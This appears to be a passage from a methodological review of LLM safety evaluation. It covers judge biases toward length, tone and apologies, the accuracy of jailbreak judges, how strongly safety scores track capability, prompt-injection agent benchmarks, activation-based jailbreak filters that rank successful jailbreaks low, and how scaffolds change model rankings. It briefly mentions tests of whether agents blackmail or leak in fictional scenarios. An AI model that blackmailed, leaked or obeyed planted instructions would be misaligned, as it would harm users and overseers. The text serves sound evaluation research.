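These figures could appear even if length had no effect on the judge, so they don't establish that length accounts for most of the original correlation. Refusing more makes a model's responses shorter on average, so controlling for length also removes part of the difference in refusal. It removes part of the difference in harmfulness too, because responses with more useful detail are longer.

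Adjusting a judge's scores for response length can remove real differences in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a known number of correct points out of ten. Where a point was missing, he often inserted a wrong statement of similar length to weaken the link between length and score. Sentence count still correlated 0.63 with the true score, so adjusting for it would remove about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variance in the scores of a judge that made no mistakes.

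If the scores still correlate after adjusting for length, that is good evidence that length alone did not produce the correlation, at least if length and the scores are roughly linearly related. But either length or the trait could have produced a correlation that disappears after the adjustment.

Evaluators can also look at whether length matters among responses of the same kind. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows how misleading it can be to pool different kinds. His study is about attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words, and not about judges. Some researchers use a score to identify the heads responsible for social bias. Alam suspected that this score tracked response length instead, so he asked a model the same 60 questions under four prompts. Over all the responses together, the score's correlation with length was −0.758,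 which seemed to confirm his suspicion. Under each prompt separately, the results were very different:

| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with the label "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Answer in detail | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

The correlation with length remained strong for direct answers but almost vanished for one-sentence answers and changed sign for step-by-step ones. A general dependence on length could not produce this pattern. The prompts differed in average length by a factor of about 38, and also in what they asked for. The prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for length.

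This result shows that a strong pooled correlation with length may have another cause. A safety evaluator who finds one should check whether it also appears within each model, and among refusals and answers separately. The result does not show that the score measures bias. Among the one-sentence answers, the "unfair" label almost always coincided with the name of a social group, so Alam could not tell whether the score followed the label or the name.

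*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) checked whether response length explained differences in refusals' safety scores. Versions of Llama 3 8B were trained to refuse either with fixed phrases or with longer explanations tailored to the request, and the version with tailored explanations got safer scores. A judge that favoured long, cautious text could have caused this difference. But among 998 refusals, length had a correlation of 0.208 with harmfulness, so longer refusals tended to get slightly worse scores. The tailored refusals averaged 71 words and the fixed ones 17, yet both had an average harmfulness score of 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5.

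These figures are weak evidence against the judge preferring long refusals. The judge gave 96.3% of the refusals the safest possible score, so the correlation depends on the other refusals, about 37 in total. Some of those may have deserved a worse score because they included general information about the harmful topic, which also made them longer.

### Editing length or tone

Editing responses lets the evaluator control what differs between them. Zhang and colleagues paired each harmful request with a terse refusal and with a padded one that added words but no content. Their judge gave both refusals the safest score. But a clear refusal is easy to recognise, and padding might change the score more for a partial answer, where the right score is less obvious.

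*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families with a wider range of edits. It used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. Each judge compared a response with an edited copy and had to say which was safer or declare a tie. The edits were supposed to leave safety unchanged, so a tie was the right answer. The judges also compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they edited all of its responses.

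| Edit | Net preference for the edited copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49% to 97% | −8 to 15 points |
| Invented authority or source | −48% to 2% | −8 to 0 points |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25% to 8% | −2 to 0 points |
| Closing offer of further help | −17% to 10% | −1 to 2 points |
| Order of the two responses (positive favours the first) | −36% to 64% | −29 to 18 points |

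Nine of the 11 judges preferred the copy that began with an apology, even when both copies then gave the same tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference. The effect was much smaller when judges compared different models, probably because real differences in content usually outweighed the apology. Apologies would therefore matter most when two models are about equally safe, which is also when a company most needs a reliable judge.

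Longer wording hardly changed the win rates, and the judges it did affect mostly chose the shorter version. This is evidence against the common belief that language models favour long responses, at least when they judge safety. The closing offer of help also had little effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant call that edit "halo", meaning a pleasant final sentence, not an impression that spreads from one trait to another.

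The judges agreed with human labels on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more were not consistently more resistant to the edits. If, for example, 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology and few of the unsafe ones do, a judge that only detects apologies will agree well with human labels, and readers won't be able to tell why from the agreement figure. The 11 judges are all from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models.

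Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of edits on ratings of general quality. Three small models rated original and edited responses from 1 to 10, with instructions to give priority to correctness. One of the edits inserted an error into the reasoning, which gives a useful comparison for the others:

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, no new information | +0.18 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
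| Cheerful tone | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.77 |
| Fearful tone | −0.44 | −0.86 | −1.95 |
| Error in the reasoning | −1.12 | −2.00 | −4.53 |

Extra words raised the ratings from two models and lowered those from the third, so no single correction for length would suit all three. A fearful tone lowered every model's ratings. Qwen3's fell by far the most, but they also fell far more than the others' for a reasoning error. In all three models, a fearful tone lowered ratings about 40% as much as an error did, so the models may differ less in their sensitivity to tone than in how much of the scale they use. This comparison is rough because the two edits were tested on different sets of questions.

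These ratings do not measure errors in judging harmfulness. A judge of quality may be right to prefer a calm answer, but a judge of harmfulness should score dangerous instructions the same in any tone. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

The effect of length may depend on how precise the judge's instructions are. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a 2026 study of exam grading, found no length bias in small language models that had a marking scheme with an official answer. Without the scheme, the models gave higher scores and disagreed more with each other. Harmful requests rarely come with an official answer, so a safety judge usually has less to compare a response with.

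Keeping content fixed while changing length is also difficult. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three annotators checked whether certain edits preserved meaning. They agreed almost perfectly about changes to formatting, formality and word order, but their average agreement was 0.69 for padded sentences and 0.40 for sentences with added explanation. Both scores were below the study's required 0.75, so the researchers dropped the two length edits.

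Some of the padding had accidentally changed the meaning. For example, "As is well known" asserts something the evidence may not support. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still thought that 32 of 46 explanatory additions changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Longer versions in other experiments may contain similar changes, so an apparent effect of length could partly come from changes in meaning.

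Chen and colleagues also point out that a valid judge must respond to relevant edits as well as ignore irrelevant ones, since a judge that labels every response "safe" is also unaffected by length and tone. They therefore made small edits that should change the verdict, such as applying a finding to a wider population or deleting the word "may". Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The judges missed deleted hedges most often, changing their verdict 21% of the time.

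These percentages apply to scientific claims, but the same design would work for harmfulness. An evaluator could delete the one detail that makes a dangerous answer usable and check that the score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the judge shouldn't be trusted just because length and tone don't affect its scores.

Human labels can contain the same artifacts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a predictor that used only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses. RewardBench, which tests models that score responses, tried to control for length by never letting the better response be longer than the worse one. As a result, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so judges could beat chance by preferring shorter responses.

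### Exchanging the judge

An evaluator may learn little about a judge from how consistent its scores are with one another. Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on his science answers. It was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the correct labels, even though the judge had accepted 10.4% of the missing points. The statistic mostly reflected how he had built the set of answers. To learn about the judge, an evaluator needs to compare its verdicts with correct labels or vary the judge or its instructions.

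*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) varied the judging instructions by comparing six published procedures for judging jailbreaks. Five were run on the same language model, while the sixth, from HarmBench, has its own classifier. One of the paper's two human-labelled datasets contains 400 responses, including refusals. The other contains 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks.

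The most accurate procedure, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and combines the scores. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% on the first. The developers of JADES also created the first dataset, which may have favoured their procedure, but JADES also did best on the second.

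The JailbreakBench procedure, which asks for one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the 330 responses without refusals, not much better than the 78% it would get by labelling every response a failed attack. The published accuracy and precision imply about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones, or 48 errors in total. These errors largely cancel out in the attack success rate, which would be about 26%, against 22% from the human labels. A nearly correct overall rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can identify which responses are harmful.

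Five procedures used the same model, so differences between them come from their instructions and how they combine scores. But all five may share that model's biases, such as a preference for apologetic responses. Their accuracy also does not show whether the remaining errors are related to length or tone.

Other studies have scored the same responses with different judge models. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a benchmark of indirectly worded prompts about self-harm, had three judges score responses to 2,001 prompts. The share of responses that met the benchmark's standard differed between judges by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the system and type of user, but the broad pattern of results stayed the same. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters, re-scored its stored responses with a panel of four judges. The comparisons between conditions held up, but the absolute attack success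 rates depended on the judge, and the paper warns against comparing them with rates from studies that used a different judge.

Zhang and colleagues also re-scored their responses with Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe content, and with GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o two sets of instructions, one from StrongREJECT and one for identifying actionable harmful detail. Lower scores are safer in every column.

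| Safety training | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | StrongREJECT score | Actionable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Fixed refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
| Ordinary refusals from another model | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% |
| Tailored explanations | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

Tailored explanations score best in every column, so it is unlikely that one judge's bias toward long refusals produced the original result. The benefit of fixed refusals depends on the judge. Llama Guard's unsafe rate fell by more than half with this training, while the StrongREJECT score got slightly worse. Both results can be correct, because Llama Guard measures whether content is unsafe and StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing an answer is.

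The agreement on tailored explanations is also limited. GPT-4o supplied two of the three columns, and when the researchers counted only highly specific harmful detail, tailored explanations did worse than fixed refusals (5.2% versus 4.0%).

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that the translation-based attack, which had scored 96.0% with string matching and 2.7% with a language model, scored 62.7% with a trained classifier. Another attack scored 37.3% with the language model and 0% with the classifier. The classifier rated one attack higher than the language model did and the other lower, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's rates into the other's. Part of the difference may come from the study's method, because for some attacks a separate model selected which response the classifier scored.

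When judges agree, they may be making the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, using responses from four open models to direct requests and several jailbreak methods. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. For example, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on one model's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on another's.

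This is far below the 88.3% that Mu found for the same classifier, and the choice of responses probably explains much of the gap. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only responses that StrongREJECT's trained model had scored as harmful. That removed most of the easy refusals and left the responses that judges are most likely to misclassify. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful. They counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the information was wrong, a standard that not every judge follows. The study shows that judges are unreliable on difficult responses, but not that they perform at chance in general.

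Its evidence about shared errors is more relevant here. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% when the other three were all wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. The drop could come from an artifact common to all four judges, from responses that are hard for any judge, or from mistakes in the human labels, which would make every judge look wrong at once.

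Jailbreaks can create such artifacts by distorting a model's output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* mentions a judge that counted responses as successes even though they contained only markers for unknown words or the end of the text. An attack that generates thousands of responses has many chances to produce one that a judge mislabels. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after correction for false successes.

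Combining judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed a jury of three models, partly by pairing a judge that preferred the first response with one that preferred the second. Deciding by majority vote, this jury was more resistant to the edits than a jury of all the large models or one of all the small models. Apologies still affected its verdicts, which is unsurprising because most of the available judges shared that bias.

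Judges whose scores correlate can also differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam. Their marks correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points. A safety benchmark with a fixed pass mark could have the same problem, and a developer who updated the judge might mistake the shift in scores for a change in the model under test.

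### Halo in language models and in people

Safety evaluators often ask one judge for several ratings of the same response. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one Claude model scored every response for both refusal and unsafe compliance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had each of six judges rate refusal, safety, helpfulness and three other qualities in a single prompt. High correlations between such ratings might come from a halo effect or from real relations between the traits.

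Sunkavalli tried to separate the two for essay scores. He used a statistical model to estimate each essay's quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion, and then removed their effects from the scores. If a judge's remaining scores for, say, organisation and grammar still rose and fell together, he treated the correlation as halo. For two sets of English essays, he could compare 11 language models with the two trained people who had marked the same essays on the same traits:

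| Essays | Halo in the two human raters | Halo in the language models | Median language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 |

No language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and most showed less than both raters. This is evidence that language models are not especially susceptible to halo, but it does not show that they are free of it, because the human raters showed a lot.

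The result also depends on how halo is calculated. Sunkavalli originally planned to compare the models' marks for Portuguese essays with people's marks for English ones, and in that comparison the models showed more halo (0.26 against 0.15). The human raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he analysed them without the models, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed them with the models. He regards the question as unresolved.

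More encouragingly, he found that when six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call instead of all at once, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main tests for the same reason. A safety evaluator could likewise ask about refusal and harmfulness in separate calls, though this would mean running the judge more often. Separate calls would prevent one answer from affecting the other, but they would not remove a preference for polite responses, because the judge would see the same response both times.

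## Relations to general capability and to behaviour outside the test

Unlike length and tone, which vary from response to response, general capability is a property of the model, so it can make two safety metrics agree regardless of their judges and formats. Desai and colleagues did not rule this out. A developer should therefore check whether a safety score measures anything that capability tests don't, and whether it predicts behaviour outside the benchmark, since a company that buys a model for its high refusal score also wants it to behave safely in use.

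### The capability component of *Safetywashing*

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out an early and large check of the first kind. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, and combined them into the first principal component:

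$$c_m=\sum_j w_j\,z_{mj}$$

Here $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. The component explained 70.8% of the variance, so a model that did well on school maths usually did well on medical exam questions. Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between this component and each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer.

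| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Three sets of jailbreak attempts | Withholding harmful answers | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
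| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

A component that captures 70.8% of the variance correlates at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708) with a typical benchmark used to build it. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look much like ordinary capability benchmarks. BBQ accuracy correlated with the component at 0.77 on disambiguated questions but −0.37 on ambiguous ones, which fits the later evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning.

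Ren and colleagues did not consider the benchmarks with negative correlations prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise those scores just by building a more capable model. This reasoning about incentives is sensible, but it does not settle construct validity. A score with a correlation of −0.88 is about as predictable from capability as one with a correlation of 0.88. Such predictability is unsurprising for WMDP, because dangerous knowledge is a kind of knowledge, but it is more worrying for sycophancy, whose definition does not require more capable models to agree with users more often.

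A correlation near zero does not validate a score either, and Ren and colleagues say so. Random numbers would also be unrelated to capability.

Two metrics for the same construct can differ greatly in how much capability they contain. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds a second term:

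$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{E\left[(p-q)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{E\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{smaller for accurate models}}$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the actual share of correct answers at that confidence. Lower is better. Suppose model A always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B always says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare the calibration of these two models would choose the wrong one.

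Some later results differ from those of 2024. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that jailbreak resistance had a correlation of 0.08 with capability among 21 models and 0.34 among 41, whereas Ren and colleagues had found moderate negative correlations. The two studies used different models and jailbreak prompts, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that a construct's correlation with capability is not fixed. Desai and colleagues also found only weak evidence that some safety benchmarks behave like capability tests.

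### Comparing models of equal capability

A safety score can correlate strongly with capability and still contain useful information about safety. An evaluator can check for this by testing whether, among models of equal capability, those with higher safety scores also do better on some other measure. The test is the same partial correlation used for response length, with capability in place of length.

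In this invented example, six models fall into three levels of capability. Each has a safety score and results on two outside tests.

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Task success | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| D | 2 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 70 | 45 |
| F | 3 | 90 | 70 | 55 |

The safety score correlates at 0.93 with task success and only 0.29 with jailbreak resistance, so at first sight it mainly predicts whether a model can complete its tasks.

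The evaluator now fits a straight line that predicts each column from capability, and subtracts the predictions from the actual scores to get the residuals. For the safety score, the line predicts 45, 65 and 85 at the three capability levels, and the residuals are −5, 5, −5, 5, −5 and 5. For task success, it predicts 30, 50 and 70, and the residuals are −5, 5, 5, −5, 0 and 0. The two sets of residuals have a correlation of 0, so capability accounts for all of the 0.93 correlation between the safety score and task success. Jailbreak resistance does not depend on capability here, so its residuals are its differences from the average of 50. These match the safety score's residuals, so the partial correlation between jailbreak resistance and the safety score is 1.

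Adjustment can therefore reveal a relation as well as remove one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* applies the same steps to ranks. It ranks the models on each measure, predicts both sets of ranks from the capability ranks, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the parts that the capability ranks do not predict. It measures capability as the average of rescaled scores on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

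### Separating a construct from model size

The adjustment is only as good as the measure of capability, which may reflect little more than model size. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, the capability component had a correlation of 0.965 with training compute.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) traces this problem to gaps in two research traditions. Psychologists' factor models separate a latent trait from measurement error but ignore model size, so the strongest factor they find is often a proxy for size. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, for example, the "comprehension" factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Computer scientists' scaling laws include size but treat benchmark scores as free of error, so the capabilities they estimate also reflect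 peculiarities of the benchmarks used.

Kearns combines the two in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Simplified, it has two steps:

$$f_m=g\,\log(\text{size}_m)+u_m \qquad\qquad x_m=L f_m+e_m$$

In the first step, model $m$'s latent capabilities $f_m$ depend partly on its size and partly on other things, $u_m$. In the second step, these capabilities produce the benchmark scores $x_m$ through the loadings $L$, with error $e_m$. Size can affect a score only through a capability, so the software does not have to add a separate factor for size.

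He fitted the model to results from a large public leaderboard of open models. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model on indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked model size disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

Kearns's model could help separate safety scores from capability scores. If larger models both refuse more harmful requests and solve more maths problems because developers put more work into every part of their training, an ordinary factor analysis might merge refusal and maths into one factor. Kearns's model could treat them as separate factors that both rise with size. But he fitted it only to capability benchmarks, so this use is untested. It also needs each model's size, which the developers of many leading models keep secret.

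### When safe behaviour requires capability

Adjusting a safety score for capability may remove part of what the score is meant to measure. A model cannot refuse a request as harmful unless it recognises the harm, and that can take knowledge and reasoning. Ai2's BenchMIRT, for example, linked the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak mainly to general reasoning.

Adjusting a refusal score for capability can remove part of what the score is meant to measure. Suppose the score is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance, willingness to refuse and skill at recognising harm, and only the skill correlates with capability, at 0.8. The whole score then correlates $0.8/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.57, with capability, and adjusting for capability removes 32% of its variance. All of this comes from recognition, which loses 64% of its own variance. The adjustment improves the score if the developer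 defines refusal as willingness, but if she defines it as declining harmful requests however people phrase them, it discards about a third of what she wanted to measure.

In other benchmarks, the effect of capability on the safety score is clearly an artifact. An agent that tries to do a harmful task and fails looks safe on AgentHarm. To measure an agent's willingness, evaluators should adjust for its competence. General knowledge tests may not be enough for this, because an agent can know a lot of science and still use tools badly.

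Whether to adjust a score for general capability also depends on what the score is for. A researcher who claims that a new training method makes models safer needs the adjusted score, since a more capable model might have improved on the benchmark without the method. Ren and colleagues were mainly worried about claims of this kind. A hospital choosing between two finished models has more use for the unadjusted score, because a model that recognises more dangerous requests protects its users better, even if it does so because it is more capable. Developers can meet both needs by reporting both scores.

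### Four benchmarks for AI agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* applies these checks to four benchmarks that developers might use to compare AI agents: R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. The researchers ran the official code on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, although only five completed AgentDojo.

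R-Judge failed a very basic test. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguished unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly classified 97% of the harmless records, but its F1 was only 0.012 higher than the constant program's.

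Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe ones. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and o3-mini scores 0.76. The choice of metric also changes how much R-Judge seems to depend on capability. F1 correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76 and balanced accuracy at 0.71, but the share of harmless records correctly identified as harmless correlated at only 0.16. The claim that R-Judge measures capability would therefore be true for the first two metrics but doubtful for the third.

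Across 18 models, the number of harmless records a model cleared on R-Judge had almost no correlation with how well it did on AgentHarm (0.02). When the researchers had tested only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so chance is enough to explain the early result, without a trade-off between judging well and behaving well. The 18-model correlation also varied, from −0.22 to 0.39, when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time.

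The benchmarks are not interchangeable, whatever the exact correlation between them. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was the worst at recognising harmless cases as safe on R-Judge. The two benchmarks can both be valid, because they test different behaviour, but a developer who reports one of them as "agent safety" could have produced a very different ranking with another.

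The researchers then compared three of the benchmarks with tests outside the original four that measured success at retail service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. The safety benchmark figures below are adjusted for capability.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
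| R-Judge, harmless records cleared | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

None of the safety benchmarks clearly predicted task success once the study accounted for capability, which is desirable for a score meant to measure safety rather than competence. The evidence is weak, however, because with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6 and may have missed fairly large ones. The correlation of −0.44 in the first row, which suggests that more capable models are more prone to blackmail, shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the panel to 40 models.

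AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance stands out. It held with a different grader, and AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests, so indiscriminate refusal probably does not explain it. But the interval is wide, and if the two models that never completed AgentHarm had both scored 0.90 for safety, the estimate would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

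The two tests also overlap in content, so the correlation is better evidence that two measures of harmful compliance agree than that they reflect a wider tendency to behave safely. The correlation was only 0.13 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, which is less like what AgentHarm tests.

### A score that ranks successful jailbreaks below failed ones

A score can measure its construct well and still mislead people about a closely related outcome. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that a filter calculates from a model's internal activity before the model writes anything. Developers validate such scores by showing that they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then use them to stop jailbreaks. In Kane's terms this is an extrapolation, because a prompt's harmfulness does not establish whether the model will comply with it.

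To test it, the researchers presented 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plainly and inside a jailbreak prompt. They generated responses with Llama 3.1 8B and had a separate judge label them. They measured the score's performance by AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC above (0.5 is chance).

| | Plain requests | Requests inside a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that produced harmful output | 5% | 27% |
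| AUROC for telling harmful from harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The danger score was good at its original task, even with the jailbreaks, but it ranked their outcomes worse than chance. A randomly chosen successful jailbreak had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. There were just 27 successes, but the 95% interval, 10.9% to 34.3%, is still well below 50%. Luo and colleagues found the same reversal with other internal scores, on three target models and with a second judge.

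A plausible explanation is that models tend to refuse requests they recognise as harmful. Those requests get high scores but fail, and the requests that succeed are the ones the model did not recognise as harmful. The score may therefore correctly measure whether a model recognises harm, and the mistake would be to expect it to predict compliance.

Luo and colleagues used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. The filter stopped 42.5% of the jailbreaks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have worked, and harmful outputs fell from 27 to 23. A developer who knew only that the score had an AUROC of 0.936 would have expected a much larger reduction.

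When the researchers used the same internal activity to train a score on actual outcomes, it predicted better, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 on held-out requests and 0.725 on a different dataset. They therefore distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that a score ranks what it was trained on, that it ranks the outcome people care about, and that a fixed threshold keeps working when the prompts change.

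### Rankings that change with the test conditions

Most safety benchmarks send questions directly to a model, but many products put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that adds instructions, tools or several rounds of calls. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores carry over from one setting to the other. The data were 60,112 scored responses from six models available in February 2026, given either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal.

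Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average safe rate. One lets the model reason in steps with simple tools, and the other adds a critic that reviews the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results. It lowered the average safe rate from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophantic answers to the same 500 questions. (Gringras had no sycophancy data for the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro.)

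| Model | Direct | Rank | Map-reduce | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 1 | 32.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 2 | 45.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 3 | 30.4% | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 4 | 33.4% | 2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 5 | 29.8% | 5 |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so the average over the five models hardly moved. The bottom four models under map-reduce are within four points of one another, and chance could easily reorder them. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus is much too large to be due to chance, and the two models have switched order. A company that chose Opus because it was the least sycophantic in direct tests would have chosen the wrong model for a map-reduce product. On the average of all the benchmarks, Llama 4 rose from last place to third, mostly because other models fell.

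These changes do not necessarily mean that the models behaved less safely. Three of the benchmarks use multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the question. When Gringras restored the options in a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models he retested recovered 40% to 91% of their lost score, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

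Answer format affected sycophancy scores even without a scaffold. On matched questions, models avoided sycophancy 33.7% of the time in multiple choice and 53.3% when they answered in their own words. Each format had its own scoring procedure, which may explain part of the gap. In multitrait-multimethod terms, some of the apparent scaffold effect is method variance.

Gringras also estimated how far an overall safety average reflects lasting differences between models. The generalizability coefficient is

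$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_\text{model}}{\sigma^2_\text{model}+\sigma^2_\text{error}}$$

where $\sigma^2_\text{model}$ is the variance between models that holds across benchmarks and scaffolds, and $\sigma^2_\text{error}$ is the variance that comes from models changing places when the benchmark or scaffold changes. A value near 1 would mean that other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind should give much the same ranking. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models in the calculation, the data cannot show whether the average is worthless or very good. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model on such a number alone.

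Gringras acknowledges a conflict of interest in the study. He built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When he left Opus out, the overall effect of map-reduce remained but shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### From a score to harm in the world

Even a score that held up in every scaffold would measure a model's responses rather than the harm they cause, which is what people care about. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found several gaps between the two. Most benchmarks (79%) mainly report the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. About two thirds (68%) test a single exchange, although harm can build up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, because nobody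 has established how much harm a point on the scale represents.

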